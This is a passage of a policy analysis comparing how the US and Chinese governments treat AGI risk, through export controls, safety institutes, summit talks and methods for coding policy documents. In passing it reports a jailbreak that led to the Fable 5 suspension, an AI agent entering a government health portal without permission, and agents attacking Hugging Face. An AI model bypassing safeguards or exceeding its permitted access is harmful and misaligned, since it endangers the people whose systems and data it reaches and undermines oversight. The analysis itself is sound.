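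The rule looks like a shift towards denying China computing power, but its timing suggests it was a response to the controversy over Huang. He had just resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Nvidia has since reinstated Huang). Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, said this controversy drove the rule. It may well explain why the rule came out that week, but it is less convincing as the reason the rule exists, because lawyers had long expected one and the House had passed a bill on remote access in January.

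The rule also came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). If Trump had wanted above all to avoid annoying Beijing, he could have waited a week. Perhaps he wanted something to bargain with.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about Commerce's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed, but within days he said no further limits on sales of older chips were needed. Cai warned in August against assuming that the Treasury is always moderate and the Pentagon always hawkish, and this episode supports her warning. The January and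 November rules partly reflect which department was in charge of each, so we should not read them as one government's changing estimate of AGI.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Commerce has also restricted AI models, ordering Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order, and calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

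The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, known software flaws. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also reports that the reason was a bypass of safeguards. Commerce had lifted the controls by July 1, again without an explanation, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports.

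For those nineteen days, the government accepted a real cost to a leading American company. Misuse is the most likely concern, since a jailbreak matters because of what people might do with it. But an American criminal could use the same trick as a foreign one, so banning only foreigners seems a poor way to prevent misuse. Commerce may have limited the ban to foreigners because its legal power covers exports and foreign nationals. Officials may also have wanted to keep a strong model from rivals, though the order applied to British users as much as Chinese ones. The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use. The case shows that the administration will sometimes put security ahead of sales, but without a stated reason, it is unclear which danger officials had in mind.

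### Beijing's choice about the same chips

The Chinese government had to decide whether to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chip. If it expected a race to AGI to be settled within a few years, it should have wanted every chip it could get. In December 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By May 2026 about ten companies had American clearance to buy it, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

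Beijing then let in some H200 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that it was approving deliveries one by one, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each by November, and that around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales to China of all its licensed products of that generation in the quarter to October. That would be only $4,000 per waiting chip. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the figure is too high.

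Beijing's restrictions are some of the best evidence that it ranks a self-sufficient chip industry above the fastest possible progress at the frontier, because it gave up computing power that its own companies had asked for. The evidence is not conclusive, because American licensing was slow too, taking more than half a year by Nvidia's account. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, so blocking some imports hurt them less than it seems. The November rule has made renting harder, so if Beijing faced the same choice again, its decision would be better evidence of its priorities. It does not face that choice for now, because Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China and has not publicly explained why.

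### Public money and company money

State funding is less informative than the chip decisions because it rarely requires governments to choose between concerns. The third round of China's state semiconductor fund, at $47 billion, is similar in size to the roughly $52 billion that the US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside for the American chip industry. Neither figure alone is enough to infer that a government was trying to build AGI. Both are also announced totals, which can differ from what governments eventually spend.

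China's older AI "megaproject", at about $300 million, was less than a hundredth the size of the chip fund. This gap is weak evidence that Beijing puts hardware far ahead of AI research, because chip factories cost billions of dollars, far more than research grants, and the two sums come from different periods. A fairer comparison of spending on applications and frontier research would use programmes from the same years and separate the cost of training new models from the cost of running existing ones.

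Subsidised computing is particularly hard to classify. A small firm that gets cheap computing under the Five-Year Plan could use it to run a customer-service chatbot or to train a new model. The announced capacity of a data centre can also overstate what developers get. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes mismatches in power supply, incompatible technology and inefficient institutions in China's plan to link data centres across regions.

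Company investment should be counted separately from government spending. Cai cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that private AI investment in 2025 was about 23 times as large in the United States as in China. She adds that this overstates the total gap because it leaves out Chinese government funds, infrastructure and other public spending. Private investment also reflects the returns investors expect rather than what officials in either country want. Low US government spending on frontier models would not show that officials thought them unimportant, because companies were already paying for them. The export licences the government grants and the power stations it permits are clearer evidence of its own choices.

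### Two safety bodies with different jobs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the renamed US AI Safety Institute. China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of CnAISDA, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

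The American institute was set up to test companies' models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government, and as of June 2025 it showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing. Its leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible, though its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

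Comparing the staff and budgets of CAISI and CnAISDA would be misleading, because CAISI has its own employees while CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the state-linked institute CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no formal secretariat, and its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua. Several members test models, some of them for catastrophic risks, so the association's own accounts would leave out most of the relevant work.

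Some of the people behind CnAISDA are clearly worried. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed the network mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions. One small sign of this is that the network's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", while its English name puts "safety" first.

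An institution without powers shows that a government is willing to be associated with an idea and to give its supporters a platform. CnAISDA cannot delay a Chinese product, so its existence doesn't show that the government would give up anything for the idea. Its lack of powers doesn't show indifference either, since another agency may hold them. China's Cyberspace Administration, which already licenses chatbots, would be a more natural place for a binding test of frontier models.

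Congress has passed no law that would let CAISI stop a model's release. But in June the Commerce Department used its export powers to take Fable 5 off the market within hours. Anthropic says the US government had helped test the model's safeguards before the launch.

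## What each side raises in talks with the other

Meeting time is scarce, so the subjects a government raises with a rival are also evidence of its priorities. They are weaker evidence than a chip licence, because negotiators choose subjects partly for bargaining advantage. A government that wants looser chip controls may play down the danger that the other side uses to justify them. Most of what outsiders know about the talks comes from participants, who have reasons to make their own side look good.

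### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI after they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times two years later that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes. They said the Chinese delegation dismissed the Americans' concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper does not say which delegation the four belonged to, but the former officials it quotes by name are American.

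CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, covers the Geneva meeting in one line, listing AI's technological risks and global governance among the topics. It does not deny the American account or mention export controls. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as focused on military uses of AI. All three accounts could be true, but they differ on the main subject, so the meeting is poor evidence of how either side ranked its concerns.

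Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two reasons for the Chinese reaction. He said Chinese officials were less "AGI-pilled" than Americans and found misalignment and loss of control rather abstract. He also said they tended to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Officials who feared a trap might call the danger academic even if it worried them a great deal.

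Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. He thinks that China fell behind at the frontier for lack of computing power rather than by choice, and that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Anthropic's Mythos model "to the point of despair". But his evidence is about technologists in 2026, while China's delegates in Geneva were mostly diplomats.

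In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to CCTV News, they also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much stricter rule. Under the wording CCTV gives, an AI system could still analyse radar data or even recommend a launch, as long as a person made the decision. Sullivan valued the accord mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the team did not seem particularly interested.

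### The revival in spring 2026

The next official dialogue took more than two years to arrange. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, called this gap remarkable given the pace of AI development (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

Contacts resumed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* cites a source who said China had proposed a formal dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min. Neither man's department specialises in AI, but Bessent was already handling trade with China, so the choice tied AI to a negotiation that both governments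 wanted to continue.

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in Beijing in May, and their governments described it differently. Bessent said they would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This concern about misuse is convenient to raise because neither government has to admit that its own conduct is dangerous. It was not entirely neutral, though, because "non-state actors" might include Chinese companies as well as terrorists. The White House had recently accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, without accusing Beijing of approving it.

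The Chinese statement did not mention any dangers. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance to benefit the whole world. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced the talks, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed them in interviews.

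Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, expected a broader agenda than in 2024. He suggested that the two sides could exchange views on youth employment, for example, and that leaving chip exports to separate meetings would improve the atmosphere. Quartz (2026) reported that by July China wanted technical rather than political talks and expected to spend a month deciding which ministries to send.

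### The Washington summit and two names for one dialogue

The US planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks during Xi's visit to Washington, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (September 7). On September 20, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Chip controls were not part of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during a round of trade consultations.

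The leaders met at the White House on September 24. The American text announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel to help calm serious incidents, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) nearly matches the American text, listing a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, but calls the dialogue a "China-U.S. AI dialogue." *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) nevertheless describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

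The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and Trump posted that Xi "seemed to like" it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry kept writing "artificial intelligence", which looks like a polite refusal to adopt the US term.

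The two governments also lack agreed definitions of the dangers. Before the September talks, the technology analyst Paul Triolo thought they might begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed a shared vocabulary for AI risks. Without one, an American official who received a Chinese warning about "loss of control" would not know whether a system had crashed or escaped, because the Chinese term is so loose. Security officials are more likely to know about the proposal because of the institute's link to the ministry, but that link does not mean the proposal is government policy.

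Xi also asked at the Washington meeting that the two countries work together to prevent misuse and abuse of AI. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* adds that he wanted them to draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. The second request is probably a mild reference to chip controls. If so, Beijing was still raising the subject it had brought up in Geneva, but outside the technical talks. Xi also told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026).

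### What the incident channel would carry

Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said in the CCTV News report of early October that he understood the channel was already running. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said in mid-November that the channel was not running and that senior officials mostly contacted each other directly. Rudd may have been counting those contacts as the channel. The White House text did not specify a starting date, which incidents would justify a warning, or what each side would have to disclose.

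Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warning but require each government to reveal more about its companies' failures.

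Melanie Sisson of Brookings separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, a distinction that roughly matches the one between misalignment and misuse. In the first hours of an incident, the government sending a warning may not know whether it is dealing with an accident or an attack. In RAND's rogue AI exercises, the players' whole response to China depended on which it was.

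Governments can share only the incidents they know about, and Triolo told VOA that both would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious ones. In the Australian case, for example, an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal in June 2026, but OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on September 10, according to CCTV News. Even a perfect channel between Washington and Beijing would not have shortened the time it took OpenAI to notice.

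The two armed forces are holding separate talks on crisis communication. Xinhua reported in September that they would sign a memorandum on the subject, and a joint working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese summary of that meeting mentions misunderstanding and miscalculation but not AI. It is unclear which communication line an officer would use if an AI system caused a military incident.

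### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10, 2026. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. He also described the direct channel for serious incidents and warned that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. In May he had talked about keeping powerful models away from outsiders, and by November he was also talking about how the two countries' own models behave. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other planned talks would still deal with misuse.

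Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first would require a person to be involved every time a drone chose a target, while the second might allow thousands of such choices after a general had approved the campaign.

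VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi asked for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. That request concerns AI in general and does not confirm a military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that by late November neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check compliance. The understanding is therefore weaker evidence of a shared position than the Lima accord, which both governments have acknowledged.

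Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to set at least minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026). In his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. At a press conference on November 20, he said the two countries could set up safeguards together, and repeated that "Whoever wins SI wins". The Chinese economist Cui Fan interprets this as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping America's technological lead (Global Times, 2026, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*). Bessent would probably accept that description, since he told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that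 American companies had to stay ahead.

None of these accounts of Shenzhen mentions an exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

### The agendas of 2024 and 2026

| Concern | Geneva and Lima, 2024 | Talks and summits, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic benefit | Not reported | "Benefits" in both governments' texts; China stresses development |
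| Military advantage | Military uses discussed; human control of nuclear decisions | Human involvement in military decisions, in Bessent's account |
| Geopolitical risk | China raises export controls | Chips kept out of the September AI discussion; channel meant to prevent escalation |
| Misalignment | US raises runaway AI; China calls it academic | Both want human control; Bessent adds incident warnings and testing |
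| Misuse | Not prominent in the accounts | Non-state actors and cyberattacks (US); "misuse and abuse" (Xi) |
| Intelligence explosion | Not reported separately from runaway AI | Not reported |

The clearest change is on misalignment. In 2024 one side raised it and the other dismissed it, but in 2026 both presidents spoke of limits or control. Discussion of military AI changed less than Bessent's announcement suggests, because the 2024 Lima meeting had already covered the most dangerous decision, the use of nuclear weapons. AI that improves itself does not appear in the public record of the talks in either year, although the third Chinese safety framework, published ten days before the Washington summit, discussed it. Officials may have raised it as part of a discussion of risk without either government saying so publicly.

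### Why the agenda changed

Officials could have changed their minds after seeing new models and incidents. The timing in Washington fits this explanation well. Sullivan said in May that the administration's lack of interest had "all changed in the past few weeks", after Mythos appeared. The same president and Treasury secretary were in office before and after, so a change of government cannot explain the shift.

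The topics American officials raised also followed events. Bessent spoke of non-state actors after Mythos, a model that people might use for hacking, and of incidents and testing after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. This change suggests that officials wanted more than something to announce, since the first topic would have been enough for that. The idea of a channel came before the attack, so the attack only made the channel's purpose clearer.

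What Beijing raises is harder to interpret. Xi's requests in Washington and Shenzhen repeat what he said in his Shanghai speech, so they add little new evidence. China's willingness in September to discuss AI without raising chips is more informative, because its delegation in Geneva had seemed unable to avoid the subject. But the same officials could raise chips in the parallel trade talks, so Beijing gave up less than it appears.

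A wish for summit results explains several things that changed beliefs do not. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each time they needed a result to announce. The AI agreements required little of either government, since they created no published obligations, and the channel was still not working almost two months after the leaders announced it. The agreements also restrained neither side. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. This explanation is compatible with real alarm, since two worried governments that distrust each other might also begin with agreements that require little.

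The third possibility is that the participants changed. Brookings calls the Geneva talks a "mismatch" because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Diplomats trained to spot American traps would naturally have seen a proposal about runaway AI as a trap. China's request for technical talks in 2026 suggests that it wanted to avoid another mismatch. But the leading figures in 2026 were finance and trade officials, who are no more expert on misalignment than diplomats are.

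Unofficial expert meetings, known as Track II dialogues, show what Chinese specialists said when diplomats were not in charge. In March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They jointly called for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The participants included Andrew Yao, who later helped lead China's AI safety network. At least some Chinese experts therefore saw runaway AI as more than an academic matter in 2024, and a different delegation might have given the Americans a different answer. But the scientists' statement does not show what the government believed.

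All three explanations probably apply, to different degrees. New beliefs explain most of the American change, at least on misuse. Chinese scientists were already concerned by 2024, and the concern reached the leaders' statements by 2026, when it also suited them diplomatically. The incident channel could help separate belief from tactics. If Beijing used it to report that a Chinese company's model had escaped its test environment, when no summit was near, it would be accepting embarrassment for very little diplomatic gain. An American warning about an American model would be just as informative.

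## Designing a measure that compares the two countries

The two governments may never send a warning over the incident channel, and if one does, outsiders may not hear of it. A team that wants to compare American and Chinese orientations now has to use existing sources. Each source measures something slightly different, so the team needs a design that keeps the measurements separate and shows the gaps.

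### A grid of concerns and sources

The design starts with a grid, with the six concerns as rows and the five meanings of orientation (attention, belief, worry, ranking and action) as columns. Published texts are enough to fill the attention column. They can also fill a cell in the ranking column if an official explicitly puts one aim or concern ahead of another. They can't fill the belief or worry columns, because an official can write about loss of control without expecting or fearing it. Those columns need answers that people gave with some assurance of privacy.

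The first table gives the best available source for each American cell. "Survey" means IST's survey of 111 national security practitioners.

| United States | Attention | Belief | Worry | Ranking | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic benefit | AI Action Plan | Survey: AI's greatest promise | Empty | Vance's Paris speech | Chip export licences |
| Military advantage | Pentagon strategies | Survey: most useful military tasks | Survey: erosion of US superiority | Hegseth's January memo | Pentagon contracts and staffing |
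| Geopolitical risk | Congressional hearings | Survey: escalation with China | Survey: erosion of US superiority | RAND exercises | Limits on renting chips |
| Misalignment | Hearings; September accord | Survey: AI outside human control | Survey: top threats | Hegseth's January memo | Research ordered in June memorandum |
| Misuse | Hearings; AI Action Plan | Survey: biological weapons | Survey: top threats | Empty | Suspension of Fable 5, probably |
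| Intelligence explosion | Hearings, rarely | Survey: date of superintelligence, a poor fit | Empty | Empty | Empty |

| China | Attention | Belief | Worry | Ranking | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic benefit | Five-Year Plan | Empty | Empty | Third TC260 framework | AI Plus programme |
| Military advantage | PLA newspaper | Empty | Empty | Empty | PLA purchase requests |
| Geopolitical risk | Xi's speeches | Empty | Empty | Empty | Limits on importing H200 chips |
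| Misalignment | TC260 frameworks | Empty | Empty | Third TC260 framework | Draft standard for AI agents |
| Misuse | TC260 frameworks | Empty | Empty | Third TC260 framework | Emergency plan of February 2025 |
| Intelligence explosion | Third TC260 framework | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Sixteen of the 30 cells in the Chinese grid are empty, including all 12 under belief and worry. The American grid has only five empty cells, but its evidence on belief and worry comes almost entirely from one survey that doesn't separate serving officials from former ones.

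The two countries can be compared only where both have an entry, which leaves 13 cells: six for attention, two for ranking and five for action. Better methods could improve the attention column fastest, because the texts already exist.

### Pairing texts by rank and audience

A fair comparison of attention needs pairs of documents that do the same job in each system. Some reasonable pairs already exist:

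- The White House's AI Action Plan (July 2025) and the State Council's AI Plus Opinions (August 2025) are both national plans that tell officials what to do.
- Vice Premier Ding's speech in Davos and Vice President Vance's in Paris came three weeks apart in early 2025, and both men were addressing foreigners.
- Xi's speech in Shanghai (July 2026) and Trump's at the United Nations (September 2026) are leaders' statements to other governments.
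- The PLA's purchase requests belong with the Pentagon's, not with Hegseth's strategy.

Some of the most interesting texts have no counterpart in the other country, such as China's summaries of Politburo study sessions and the televised hearings at which US legislators interrupt witnesses. The team can use these texts to follow one country over time but should leave them out of the comparison.

Chinese documents are harder to collect than they used to be. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 337,038 documents from China's central authorities and sorts them by legal rank, from national laws down to ministerial rules. The collection is an excellent basis for pairing Chinese documents with US ones, but it stops in March 2023, a month before the Politburo first called for developing general AI. *Introducing the China Policy Document Navigator* (Naughton and Yang, 2025) describes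 a database of more than 46,000 documents on science and technology policy that covers only 2011 to 2022. Naughton says that tensions with the United States have led China to release far fewer documents and to take some down.

zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an unofficial index, lists 40 dated documents from July 2017 to October 2026. A team can use it to find documents but should not treat it as a sample. The team should also save a copy of every document on the day it appears, because texts that later disappear may differ systematically from those that stay online.

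Two collections of documents can be similar in size without being comparable. *PolicyLLM* (2026), a test of how well language models understand policy, uses 721 Chinese and 603 American policies, but all the Chinese policies come from the State Council's online repository, so anything that the Party or the PLA published only elsewhere is missing.

### From passages to shares

Coders then divide each document into passages and tag every passage that mentions a concern. A concern's salience share is the number of passages that mention it divided by the number of coded passages about AI. If a plan has 120 passages on AI, of which 60 mention growth and six mention loss of control, the shares are 50 percent and 5 percent. One passage can mention several concerns, so the shares can add up to more than 100 percent. The team should calculate shares for each document and then average them, so that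 one very long plan doesn't dominate the result.

The share of AI passages devoted to each concern can't measure how much a government cares about AI overall. The Comparative Agendas Project offers a model for measuring that. It grew out of an American project that Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed to track the policy issues on government and public agendas over time. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) describes the Comparative Agendas Project's master codebook as validated for comparisons across countries. With a similar codebook, a team could first measure AI's share of the whole agenda and then each concern's share within AI.

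The codebook for AI needs a seventh category for economic harm, because the six concerns leave it out. This category would cover American worries about jobs and electricity bills, and the opinions on adapting employment to AI that the State Council's General Office issued in October 2026.

Coders should read each text in its original language, because a translator will already have made the judgments that coders are supposed to make. The codebook can include rules for phrases known to be easily misread. References to "autonomously controllable" chips count as geopolitical risk, whereas references to keeping AI under human control count as misalignment. Coders tag "loss of control" as "unclear" when it appears without further explanation. They treat "super intelligence" in White House texts as ordinary AI unless the context indicates more than that.

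Slogans are a bigger problem. In *Slogans or Stance?*, Gong and Sun (2026) studied 80 speeches by leaders and regulators of China's central state-owned companies. One stock phrase, about cultivating world-class enterprises, appeared in 44 of them. When they rewrote substantive passages in the style of slogans, a keyword count scored the new versions higher for entrepreneurial spirit. A keyword count would probably overrate slogan-heavy AI plans in the same way.

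Their rule is that a paragraph is a slogan if someone could move it word for word into another company's speech and it would still read naturally. For AI policy, the test could be whether a paragraph would fit equally well in a plan for quantum computing. The team should publish each share with and without slogans, and apply the same test to American texts, where "Whoever wins SI wins" would count as a slogan.

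Mentions also differ in how strongly they bind officials. Sun and colleagues sort Chinese directives into five kinds, based on whether lower officials may not do something, may or may not do it, may do it flexibly, may do it, or must do it. Adding this code to the measure would distinguish the Five-Year Plan's clause on exploring paths to general AI from a binding target with a deadline. A simple share would count the two equally.

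### Whether two coders agree

The shares mean little if two people applying the same codebook often disagree. Suppose two coders read the same 200 passages and decide whether each one mentions loss of control. Both answer yes for 20 passages and no for 160. They disagree on the other 20, with each coder answering yes for ten of them.

The two coders agree on 180 of the 200 passages, or 90 percent. But most passages don't mention loss of control, so even careless coders would agree most of the time. Each coder answered yes for 30 passages, or 15 percent. Two people who answered yes at random at that rate would both answer yes 2.25 percent of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both answer no 72.25 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so they would agree 74.5 percent of the time by chance.

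Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.61 is respectable for a difficult concept, but the two coders agreed on only half of the 40 passages that at least one of them flagged.

Rare concerns make this worse. If the coders had agreed on yes for only two passages and on no for 178, and had split on 20 as before, raw agreement would still be 90 percent, but kappa would fall to about 0.11. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found this pattern when they repeated 14 coding tasks from political science. In four tasks with a rare category, the three human coders agreed on more than 85 percent of texts, while a close relative of kappa stayed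 below 0.45. Passages about an intelligence explosion will be rarer still, so the team should test its coders on a sample with likely mentions added, but should not use that sample to estimate the share.

Clearer rules and training both increase agreement between human coders. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Sun and colleagues' three coders spent three months practising and discussing their results, and their agreement rose from 0.670 to 0.864.

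Some passages will stay ambiguous however good the rules are. Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting them all as no, then all as yes, and reporting the range. If the 20 disputed passages in the example are truly ambiguous, loss of control appears in between 10 and 20 percent of passages. A finding that one country mentions loss of control more is convincing only if the two countries' ranges don't overlap.

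### Language models as coders

There are at most a few dozen paired documents, so people can read them all. Language models are more useful for bulk material, such as thousands of purchase requests or the statements of every member of Congress. A researcher has already used models to score the congressional statements, without a full set of human ratings to check the scores against.

Recent tests of models as coders seem to conflict. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the same codebooks as their human coders. All but the oldest model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. But the human coders had no training or practice, so matching their level of agreement is a weaker result than it sounds.

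The models did much worse on Chinese policy. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) asked models to compare an earlier Chinese directive with a later one and decide whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the policy, or was unrelated to it. Leading commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a kappa below 0.3 against expert labels. A much smaller open model trained on expert labels reached 0.524, close to the 0.527 between two human experts.

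Task difficulty probably explains more of the gap than language does. Sun and colleagues tested models on a simpler task in Chinese, sorting paragraphs into instructions, prohibitions and neutral text. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, scored 0.618 without training on human labels and 0.841 with it. Deciding whether a passage mentions loss of control is more like sorting paragraphs than comparing two directives. The flagship models that Chang and colleagues tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

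A model can agree well with human coders and still lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models they tried led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, most often by missing a real effect. A dishonest researcher could have produced a false positive for 94 percent of the untrue hypotheses by choosing among models and prompt wordings. Many people already have a view on whether China is racing to AGI, so a team should publish which model and prompt it will use before it sees any results.

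The language of the instructions could also affect the coding. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), five of seven models shifted that way, which could easily be chance. Both studies were about political leanings, whereas a coder only applies a rule, so the effect on coding may be small. This is easy to check by running the same passages with Chinese and then English instructions and seeing whether the tags change.

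### Correcting a model's count

Even a fairly accurate model will badly overcount a rare concern. Suppose 2 percent of passages really mention an intelligence explosion, and the model catches 80 percent of those mentions (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95 percent of the other passages (its specificity).

Of 1,000 passages, 20 contain a real mention, and the model flags 16 of them. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980, which is 49 passages. About three-quarters of its 65 flags are therefore false, and the estimated share is 6.5 percent, more than three times the true share of 2 percent.

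Epidemiologists have the same trouble with imperfect medical tests. The standard correction, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain, works backwards from the reported share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

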